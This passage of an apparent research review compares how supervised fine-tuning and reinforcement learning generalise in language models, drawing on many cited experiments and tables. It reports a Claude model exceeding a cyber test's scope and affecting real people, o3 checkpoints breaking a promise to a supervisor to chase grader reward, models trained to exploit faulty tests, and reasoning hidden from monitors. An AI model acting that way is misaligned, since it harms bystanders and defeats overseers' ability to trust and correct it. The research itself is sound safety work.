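The reports in the main test were artificial and written in a confident, official style. On 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, seven models still gave unfaithful summaries 37% to 46% of the time when asked directly. The models almost never reversed a claim, though. They usually weakened it in ways some readers would consider good reporting, such as writing that a post "claims" something it had presented as confirmed.

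### How far does principled training carry?

Kutasov and colleagues are optimistic that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can improve its conduct well beyond the training examples. Another experiment from Anthropic's research programme supports their optimism. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with several exchanges, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But researchers already knew how to measure all of these failures, so the result offers less reassurance about failures that nobody has thought to test for.

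The main evidence for caution comes from Anthropic's own models. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the extra cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, presumably including this one, but they did not prevent this behaviour.

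In December, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described how Anthropic's interpretability team had turned towards such incidents. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both this and the May results can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and most of their success came from a few. Even the advice data did little good without the final rewriting step. Training can carry over to unfamiliar settings, but a developer can't assume that training on a new set of well-meant examples will do so.

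Checking is also becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who rely on written reasoning may miss more of what leads to a bad action, so his team is working on ways to monitor internal states directly.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. A failure of safety training to carry over to a new setting would be of the second kind. The report argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For context-dependent misalignment, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

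METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. On that view, the case for low risk will weaken as the models become more capable, unless the evidence about their training improves.

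## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than imitation?

Anthropic improved Claude's conduct in unfamiliar settings by training it on difficult advice with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is learning by imitation. Many researchers would have expected this to work poorly, because they think a model trained by imitation learns its examples too narrowly, while reinforcement learning carries over to new tasks. Most direct comparisons support this view, but recent experiments suggest that much of the difference comes from whose responses the model learns from and how many it gets.

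### Two ways to change the same probabilities

SFT makes someone else's response more probable, while reinforcement learning makes the model's own responses more probable if they score well. As before, π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is its score, or reward. Write y* for the example response. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to raise a quantity fastest. The two methods move the parameters along these gradients:

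SFT: ∇ log π(y* | x)

Reinforcement learning: the average, over the model's own responses y, of r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The second formula is called a policy gradient. Developers usually compare each reward with the average for the same prompt. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a maths problem, and the two right ones earn 1 point each while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO, a common algorithm, subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each right solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, whereas SFT could still give it a correct solution to copy.

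Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, showed that the SFT gradient is also a policy gradient, with an unusual reward:

∇ log π(y* | x) = the average, over the model's own responses y, of [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] / π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x)

SFT's implicit reward is zero for every response except an exact copy of the example, for which it is 1/π(y* | x), the inverse of the probability that the model would write that example. The reward is therefore 2 if the model would write the example once in two attempts, and 100 if it would write it once in 100. Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's poor generalisation to this weighting, because it produces very large updates towards responses that are improbable under the model.

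The equation is correct, but it doesn't prove much. SFT trains on the example directly, so the model doesn't have to write it by chance, and on average the reward of 100 exactly cancels the rarity of the response. The equation does show that SFT gives an improbable example full weight, whereas reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 would weight the same response by its probability, so it would hardly move the model towards something it almost never writes.

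Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model currently gives that token. The table shows DFT applied to the earlier example about the capital of France.

| Response token | Probability before | Change in score, SFT | Change in score, DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.20 | +0.80 | +0.16 |
| Full stop | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| End marker | 0.10 | +0.90 | +0.09 |

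SFT changes the end marker most and DFT changes it least. DFT therefore strengthens what the model already tends to write, and should be slow to teach it anything new.

Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 maths problems. Averaged over five maths tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. On the test of olympiad problems, SFT lowered the model's score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. Since the training data and tests were all maths, the comparison measures transfer to different problems more than to different kinds of task.

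### Experiments that favour reinforcement learning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made an early comparison in 2023, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models to summarise texts and to follow instructions. They trained the summarising models on Reddit posts and also tested them on news articles. RLHF generalised better than SFT, especially when the new prompts differed more from the training data. But it also made a model's responses to the same prompt much more alike. This is to be expected from a method that repeatedly favours the model's best-scoring responses. OLMo 2 also got worse at giving varied answers with each stage of post-training.

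The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and two tasks whose rules they could change. In the first, the model has to make 24 from four playing cards by arithmetic. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model navigates city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a text version and a version with images. The researchers first trained the model briefly with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning.

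| Task with changed rules | Before further training | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The damage from SFT is more striking than the gains from reinforcement learning, which were only about 3 points in the card game. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% presumably happened because the model kept giving compass directions, which would be wrong at almost every step under the new rules. The model still needed a first stage of SFT before reinforcement learning so that it would produce answers in a usable format.

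A method may transfer better simply because it learns its training problems more thoroughly. *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026) controlled for this. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 programming problems, one using SFT on reference solutions with written reasoning and the other using reinforcement learning based on whether its programs worked. They compared the versions at points in training when both solved about the same share of the training problems. The table shows the comparison at about 70%.

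| Test | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training problems, in Python | 26% | 69% | 71% |
| The same problems, in C++ | 24% | 44% | 63% |
| The same problems, retold with a new story | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Other problems of the same type | 24% | 18% | 32% |
| Other recent problems | 22% | 20% | 34% |

SFT did not improve the model's performance on training problems retold with a new story, even though the same solutions still worked. Each row covers only 64 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the methods is larger than that in every row except the first. However, the gap depends on how far training has gone. When both versions solved only about 40% of the training problems, SFT did better in C++, with 41% against 34%.

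Zhang and colleagues also tried rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on correct solutions sampled from a model. This preserved more performance on distant problems than SFT on the reference solutions did. Both methods use an imitation loss, so the source of the solutions must explain part of the original gap.

### What changes inside the model

Shi, Han and colleagues (*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, 2026) looked for the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning in the models' internal states. They trained each of two base models twice on the same dataset, once by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher's full solutions and once by reinforcement learning with rewards based on the outcome.

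For Qwen2.5-7B, SFT and reinforcement learning did about equally well on MATH500, a set of competition problems (69.2% and 71.4%). On five tests of general knowledge and common sense, the model's average fell from 53.7% to 40.8% after SFT and rose to 55.6% after reinforcement learning. Here reinforcement learning mainly preserved what the model could already do. Qwen3-4B gained more from reinforcement learning, going from 38.0% to 47.8%, but most of that gain came from CommonsenseQA, where the base model had scored 20.1%. That is no better than guessing on five-option questions, so part of the gain may come from learning to give an answer in the expected form.

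To compare the models' internals, the researchers trained a sparse crosscoder, a small network that describes the states of several models with one shared list of features. SFT quickly introduced many features specific to the tuned model, and these features then stopped changing. Reinforcement learning made smaller changes to the features and continued to change them throughout training.

Shi and colleagues then took questions that the model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning, and picked out the features that had become more active on them in every task. Switching these features off lowered the trained model's scores, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen features that were active when the model succeeded. Strengthening the same features in the base model was a more informative test. It raised the model's scores even on tasks the researchers had not used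 to find the features, so some of what the model needed was already in the base model, as in the studies of instruction tuning.

### Is it the method or the data?

The SFT models in that study learned from a teacher's responses, while the reinforcement learning models learned from their own, so the comparison varied the source of the responses as well as the training method. Two later papers from 2026 argue that differences like this have made SFT look worse than it is.

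Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning and that other researchers stopped training early. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long solutions from a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths but worse on IFEval, the test of output constraints, and its responses had become very long. After eight passes, its responses were shorter again and it scored higher than the base model on most tests, including IFEval.

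Repetition helped more than variety when the number of training steps was the same. Eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 46.8% for a single pass over all 20,000. Gekhman and colleagues found the opposite with unfamiliar facts, where extra passes did harm, so a developer can't use one stopping rule for both kinds of data.

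The content of the examples mattered just as much. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B-Base.

| SFT data | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 95.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same problems with short solutions | 82.4% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath, solutions of uneven quality | 74.8% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

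Training on examples from a simple arithmetic game improved science answers, presumably because the model learned to backtrack and check its work. Training on NuminaMath, however, lowered all three scores. Wu and colleagues had trained on a sample from NuminaMath, so part of DFT's advantage may come from giving little weight to poor examples.

The benefits depended on the model. Weaker models given the same data gained little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its substance. Long reasoning also weakened safety training much more than short solutions did. Some models answered harmful requests after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes".

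Ren and colleagues thus showed that SFT can generalise, but not the stronger claim that it generalises as well as reinforcement learning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues tested the stronger claim in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and measured its average score on twelve reasoning tests in other subjects. Reinforcement learning raised that score from 33.8 to 43.8.

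The SFT models learned from one correct solution to each problem, written either by a larger model, Qwen3-14B, or by the model trained with reinforcement learning. Both versions did about as well at maths as the reinforcement learning model, but worse in other subjects. Solutions from the reinforcement learning model worked better than those from Qwen3-14B, and a 70/30 mixture of the two worked best.

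But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem, so it had learned from eight times as many responses. Hou and colleagues therefore used SFT on as many correct solutions as had appeared during reinforcement learning, about 39,000, which nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total number of responses, closed it. The researchers suggest that imitating incorrect attempts can help because many of them contained correct steps. When 90% of the responses came from the reinforcement learning model and 10% from the larger one, SFT generalised better than reinforcement learning.

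The paper attributes the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. A language model identified 138 methods in the solutions, and larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. Models tuned on those datasets used the rare methods more often on other subjects.

The result seriously challenges the slogan, but it doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because most of the best SFT data came from a model already trained with it. The experiment shows that imitation can pass on the ability to generalise that a model gains from reinforcement learning.

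Some of the gap in the first comparison probably came from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question, the untrained model scored 9.2%, the reinforcement learning model 45.7% and the SFT model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1%. Even guessing would score about 10%, so the SFT model was probably giving answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

The common point in these findings is that models generalise better when trained on responses close to what they would write themselves. Reinforcement learning supplies such responses automatically, while SFT has to get them from another source.

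### What carries over

The habit of checking an answer may carry over. In arithmetic problems, *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the skill of writing a candidate answer from the skill of deciding whether to keep it or try again. Reinforcement learning improved the decisions more than the candidates. Models trained by SFT often write phrases such as "let me recheck" without benefiting from them. In an earlier experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite, such models turned a wrong answer into a right one only 3% to 5% of the time, however many corrections their training data contained.

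Checking an answer is useful on almost any task, but so is working out what is rewarded by the grader, the program or model that scores responses in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses "reward-seeking" for the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't reveal reward-seeking as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

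The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the models' beliefs. They took checkpoints, or saved versions, from different points in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and tuned two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and in the other's these preferences were reversed. The researchers put these claims in training documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

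Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents. Its behaviour changed little when it was told that the grader wanted the task finished, but almost completely when it was told that the grader wanted honesty.

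To test whether later checkpoints simply absorb documents better, Højmark and colleagues attributed harmless preferences about coding style, such as which kind of loop to write, to various authorities. Over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences tended to grow during training, while the influence of other authorities, compared with each other, changed little or not at all. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and its absence in vigji's experiment with Olmo 3 suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Training a model to cheat appears to increase reward-seeking. In versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit faulty tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original.

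### Why more varied training may not remove reward-seeking

The usual way to stop a model from learning a misleading rule is to add training examples on which the rule fails, such as the requests for criticism of an essay in the earlier toy case. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full reward on every new example, so training does not discourage its strategy.

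More varied training might even help reward-seeking spread. Apollo Research, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published a framework for measuring training pressures. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy mathematical model, proposes the same hypothesis.

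Suppose a model can earn reward either through a trick that works on only one kind of task or through a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. Each trick starts out 1,000 times as probable as the general strategy, and each training step multiplies the relative probability of every strategy that works on that step by 1.01.

- With 1,000 steps on one kind of task, the trick and the general strategy grow equally, so the trick stays far ahead.
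- With 100 steps on each of ten kinds, each trick grows by a factor of 2.7 and the general strategy by about 21,000. The general strategy ends up ahead of each trick by almost 8 to 1.

In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it was at the start. On a log-log plot of variety against starting probability, the boundary where reward-seeking begins to dominate is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

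But "do what the user asks" is also a general strategy, so varied training should favour it over narrow tricks too. Whether it gains more than reward-seeking depends on how probable each was after pre-training and on how accurate the grader is. Reward-seeking has an advantage when the grader rewards things that users or developers didn't want.

### From maths to following instructions

Most of the comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning use maths, code or games, where a program can check the answer. Many ordinary requests can't be checked this way, so reinforcement learning has to rely on a reward model, which may be wrong about unfamiliar prompts, as Clymer and colleagues found.

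Better reasoning from maths training also seems to carry over only weakly to following instructions, whether the training is SFT or reinforcement learning. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, SFT on maths with long reasoning raised the IFEval score of Qwen3-14B by 4.7 points and that of Qwen3-8B by 1.8, but lowered that of InternLM2.5-20B by 4.2. All three models scored higher on IFEval when trained on short solutions to the same problems than when trained on long reasoning. In Wei, Su and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on maths did little to improve IFBench scores.

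The 2023 comparison by Kirk and colleagues is more relevant because it used summaries and ordinary instructions. However, it tested RLHF on small models that are now old, and it didn't equalise the data as Hou and colleagues did. The reward model had learned from human preference judgements that the SFT model never received, so some of RLHF's advantage may have come from those judgements rather than from reinforcement learning.

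## How much does more varied training data help?

With any training method, more varied examples can help in two ways. They can cover kinds of prompt that were missing from the old data. They can also contradict a misleading rule that happened to fit the old examples, so the model may improve even on kinds of prompt that the new data still lack. Experiments often show the first effect but only sometimes the second.

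Developers can add variety with more tasks, with more wordings of each task, or with more types and combinations of output constraint.

### More tasks, same number of examples

Larger datasets are usually more varied, so researchers have to hold the number of examples fixed to measure the effect of variety. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) did this in *Only-IF* with a toy task in which the model applies a replacement rule to a string. Given the rule "iss → art", for example, the model should replace the first "iss" with "art", so "mississippi" becomes "martissippi".

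One study trained very small models, always on a million examples, and varied only the number of different rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples per rule. Models trained on more than 1,000 rules could apply new ones, although they had fewer than 1,000 examples per training rule. Presumably a model can memorise a few hundred rules separately, but with a thousand, the general procedure is easier to learn.

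The rules also had to differ enough from one another. Some models learned only rules for highly repetitive strings, such as "aaabbbccc", and failed on less repetitive ones. Adding rules for periodic and mirrored strings helped if there were enough of them.

The same researchers then tuned Mistral 7B, a base model, on real data. They started with UltraInteract, a collection of maths, coding and logic problems, and replaced half of it with more general requests.

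| SFT data | Examples | IFEval | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraInteract only | 20,000 | 25.3% | 47.3% |
| Half UltraInteract, half Alpaca | 20,000 | 36.4% | 51.5% |
| Half UltraInteract, half OpenOrca | 20,000 | 43.9% | 49.0% |
| UltraInteract only | 80,000 | 24.7% | 51.6% |

Using four times as much data of the same kind did not improve scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow constraints on their output, while the mixtures raised scores a lot. But ordinary requests resemble IFEval's prompts more than maths problems do, so part of the gain may come from a closer match to the test rather than from variety.

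A specialist model's training data can also be too varied. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, tuned on 20,000 examples, averaged 64.2% on four programming tests when all the examples were code. Replacing 2,000 of them with general requests raised the average to 67.1%, slightly above the 66.4% it reached with 75,000 code examples. Replacing 5,000 instead gave only 64.5%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, compared several kinds of variety in training data. They built sets of equal size from 117,000 requests, tuned models, mostly Llama 2 7B, on them, and had a language model judge the responses. A score of 50 means a model did as well as one tuned on 10,000 random examples. The table gives the approximate change in score between the least and most varied sets, based on the paper's fitted lines.

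| What varied | 10,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of the requests | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Tags describing each request | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Words in the requests | −5.5 | −1.8 |
| Words in the responses | +5.4 | +10.1 |

Li and colleagues think the variety of words in the responses matters most because SFT computes its loss only on the response. However, the model that judged the results had also written the training responses. Sets with more varied words may also contain longer responses, which judges often favour. The test prompts were general requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety helps with unfamiliar requests.

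### More wordings, including bad ones

Early studies found that training on several good wordings of each task worked better than training on one. This was true for T0 and for the model in *MultiInstruct* (2022), which reads images as well as text. With five wordings per task, the *MultiInstruct* model did better on new tasks and depended less on how the instruction was phrased.

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (October 2025), Alajrami, Tan and Aletras deliberately damaged the instructions in about 123,000 SFT examples. They used six methods: deleting common words such as "the", deleting random words, shuffling words, replacing words, inserting words, and adding misspellings. They tuned four base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on versions of this data with anywhere from none to all of the instructions damaged, then tested the models on clean and noisy questions.

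The benefits were mostly small. On MMLU with noise in every instruction, training on fully noisy data raised scores by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points compared with training on clean data. The gain was larger for Qwen2.5 7B on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. With noisy test instructions, it scored 50.6% after clean training and 54.8% after training with noise in half the instructions. But the untuned model had scored 54.9%, so the noise mostly kept tuning from lowering the score.

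The maths results look unreliable. Qwen2.5 7B, tuned on clean data, scored 12.6% on GSM8K when a quarter of the instructions were noisy but 44.6% when all of them were, which makes little sense unless something went wrong in the scoring.

In another run, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled the words of every training instruction. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 62.3% on BBH with clean questions, compared with 60.9% after training on normal instructions. They suggest that noise stops the model from relying on particular phrasings. A simpler explanation is that much of SFT's effect comes from the responses, as the experiments on response tuning showed. The noisy tests used the same six kinds of damage as the training data, so they can't show whether a model would handle other kinds.

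A study from May 2026 did test unseen changes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, examined models that read a network, such as papers linked by citations, in compressed form. The usual task is to name the subject of a paper. The researchers changed the instruction in four ways:

- **Rephrasing** asks for the same thing in other words.
- **Relabelling** replaces the list of subjects with a new list.
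- **Reversing** asks for the least likely subject, and the model fails if it repeats its original correct answer.
- **Randomising** replaces the task with an irrelevant sentence about ducks planning a concert, and the model fails if it names a subject anyway.

They then tuned two models, LLaGA and GraphGPT, with ten rephrased and ten relabelled templates, keeping the training set the same size. The table gives average success rates.

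| Instruction | In the new training data? | LLaGA before | LLaGA after | GraphGPT before | GraphGPT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 85% | 86% | 54% | 59% |
| Rephrased | Yes | 83% | 86% | 44% | 58% |
| Relabelled | Yes | 16% | 90% | 36% | 58% |
| Reversed | No | 3% | 2% | 48% | 28% |
| Randomised | No | 3% | 0% | 82% | 66% |

Both models improved on every kind of instruction in the new data but got worse, on average, on both kinds it left out. More practice at naming subjects apparently made them do so more persistently. These are unusual models with a narrow task, so a general assistant might do better.

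### More types and combinations of constraint

Pyatkin and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on constraints. They took requests from Tülu 3's SFT data and added constraints from IFEval and from their own training set, IFTrain. The reward for a response was a weighted sum of the constraints it satisfied. Most runs used the GRPO algorithm and 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. They call this training IF-RLVR.

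Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. With the new training, the scores were 92.2% and 45.9%, although the paper's tables give the IFBench score as 44.6%. The comparison slightly understates the gain, because the new training started from an earlier version of the model, after DPO but before RLVR, which scored 81.1% and 25.5%.

Training covered all of IFEval's constraint types, so only the IFBench gain is evidence of transfer to new types. That gain was uneven, with success rising from 7% to 48% on constraints on word choice but only from 45% to 53% on counting.

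Pyatkin and colleagues then varied the training data in four ways.

**Constraints per prompt.** Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than stopping at three, even though no prompt in either test has more than three. Developers now do this routinely; *Rufus-Air*, for example, uses prompts with two to six constraints.

The researchers trained on IFTrain's 29 constraint types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. The full combination gave the best IFEval score, but the number of IFEval types made less difference to the IFBench score.

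Many constraints contain a number, such as the maximum number of sentences. In one version, this maximum ranged from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. Models trained on such separate ranges consistently did worse than models trained on the test range, even though the type of constraint was the same. Models trained on a wider range that included the test range did about as well as those trained on the test range alone, and often better.

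Removing the whole category of length or keyword constraints from the training data lowered the IFEval score most, while removing the letter case or format category hardly changed it. But before training, the model already satisfied 94% of the format constraints and 83% of the case constraints, compared with 69% of the length constraints. It had less to learn about format and case, so the result doesn't show that it learned them from the other categories.

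The training method mattered too, though mostly for familiar constraints. With the same prompts and starting model, GRPO scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7%, but on IFBench GRPO scored 30.6% and DPO 29.3%. These results depend heavily on details, since this GRPO run scored 14 points lower on IFBench than the main one.

Reasoning at length may help more with new constraints. The Llama 3.1 8B base model reached 54.1% on IFBench when it was trained directly, with a template that encouraged it to reason before answering. Tülu 3, which comes from the same base model, reached 44.6%. The runs differed in both starting point and template, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

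### The cost of rewarding only the constraint

Because the checking programs don't measure the quality of the answer, Pyatkin and colleagues' models learned to satisfy the constraint at the expense of the task. Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges responses to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. GPT-4.1 also rated the model's responses lower after the training when it judged how well they answered the original request, ignoring the constraint.

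To correct this, the researchers added a reward model that judges the whole response. Write V for the reward from the constraints and S for the reward model's score. The final reward is:

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0 or less

A response that earns 1 point for its constraints therefore gets 2 points in total if it is also a good answer and 0.5 if it isn't. The model's AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but its IFBench score fell to 30%, so it kept less than a quarter of its gain on new constraints. It had trained for only 1,100 steps, and the comparison might look better after a longer run.

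In October 2026 Goldstein and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by making content part of the constraints. Their training set, LIFT-Train, has 34,258 examples. One task of this kind asks for a document about the ice hockey world championships, with a section that must trace the tournament's origins, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be written in German. The outline accounts for 10% of the reward and everything else for 90%, so a response that only satisfies the formatting rules gets very little reward.

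Qwen2.5 7B's responses kept shrinking when it was trained on IFTrain, to a median of 18 words after 390 steps, but not when it was trained on LIFT-Train. They also didn't keep shrinking when the researchers removed LIFT-Train's outlines to make its prompts look more like IFTrain's. This suggests that the content requirements prevented the shrinking, though the subjects of the prompts still differed. The language model that judges content had an F1 score of 0.73 against human judgements, where 1 is perfect. LIFT-Train hardly improved performance on requests written by people, so preventing the shrinking did not by itself produce broad generalisation.

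### Fewer but better examples

If quality matters more than quantity, as LIMA suggested, a developer could keep only the best examples. Han and Huang (2026) tested this in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, comparing five ways of choosing 10% of the data from two SFT datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Their own method puts each example in a prompt and measures how much it helps the model predict the responses to related examples.

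When a language model judged the responses, models trained on each selected subset beat those trained on the full data. With the new method's subsets, wins exceeded losses by 17 to 31 percentage points. But on IFEval, training on the full data gave the highest scores for both models and both datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B and the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, the score was 48.8% with all the examples, 42.4% with the best subset and 34.1% with the worst. In the other three cases, the best subset scored about 1 to 3.5 points lower than the full data.

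Han and Huang conclude that following instructions depends more on coverage than other abilities do. Their result fits that view, but using a tenth of the data reduces both the number of examples and their variety, and they didn't vary the two separately.

### Which gains go beyond the training data?

Several studies found that practice in one format helped with another. Pyatkin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on IFBench constraints in two forms. The user either includes the constraint in the original request or waits for the model's answer and then asks for a rewrite that meets the constraint.

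| Training prompts | Constraint with the request | Constraint in a later message |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint with the request | 45.9% | 71.7% |
| Constraint in a later message | 34.7% | 68.6% |
| Both | 54.8% | 72.9% |

Training on the first form prepared the model for the second at least as well as training on the second itself. Training on the second form was less effective preparation for the first than training directly on the first. The mixture gave the best results on both forms.

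Goldstein and colleagues found partial transfer between tasks with and without outlines in Qwen3-32B. Compared with training on a mixture of the two, training only on tasks with outlines gave about two-thirds of the improvement on tasks without them, and training only on tasks without outlines gave about half of the improvement on tasks with them.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 single-message requests, each with an expert-written checklist of typically 19 requirements. This training also helped in conversations, where the model's success at remembering earlier instructions rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. The researchers suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive all at once or over several messages.

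Developers can't list every kind of instruction they have missed, so *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. One copy of a model adds constraints to 5,120 basic instructions and gets a higher reward when a second copy fails to satisfy them. A filter removes contradictory instructions, and the second copy then trains on the rest. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's score on IFEval rose from 73.9% to 78.6%, compared with 75.9% when the difficulty of the instructions stayed fixed. The model also improved on five other tests, including one in several languages and one for agents. The generated constraints may overlap with those in the tests, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement is transfer.

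The table sorts the experiments by whether variety helped only with what the training data covered.

| What varied | Within the range covered | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement rules (Zhang, Wang and Charton) | Improved | Improved on new rules, but not from one narrow type to others |
| Noise in instructions (Alajrami and colleagues) | Small, uneven gains | Not tested |
| Instructions for graph models (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) | Improved, sometimes greatly | Mostly got worse |
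| Constraint types in IFTrain (Pyatkin and colleagues) | Improved | Improved on IFBench, but not on requests written by people |
| Tasks in LIFT-Train (Goldstein and colleagues) | Improved greatly | Improved in the other format, but hardly on requests written by people |
| Expert checklists (*ComplexConstraints and Beyond*) | Improved | Improved in conversations |

When variety helped with new prompts, those prompts mostly called for a procedure the model had already practised, such as applying a stated rule or keeping track of several requirements. The graph models failed when a new instruction required them to stop doing what every training example had rewarded. Variety may therefore help only when a model can reuse what it has practised. None of these studies tested that explanation directly, but it would also fit Anthropic's finding that practice in reasoning about other people's dilemmas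 improved Claude's own conduct. If it is right, more examples of ordinary tasks won't teach a model when to depart from its usual response, and developers will have to include examples where that response is wrong.
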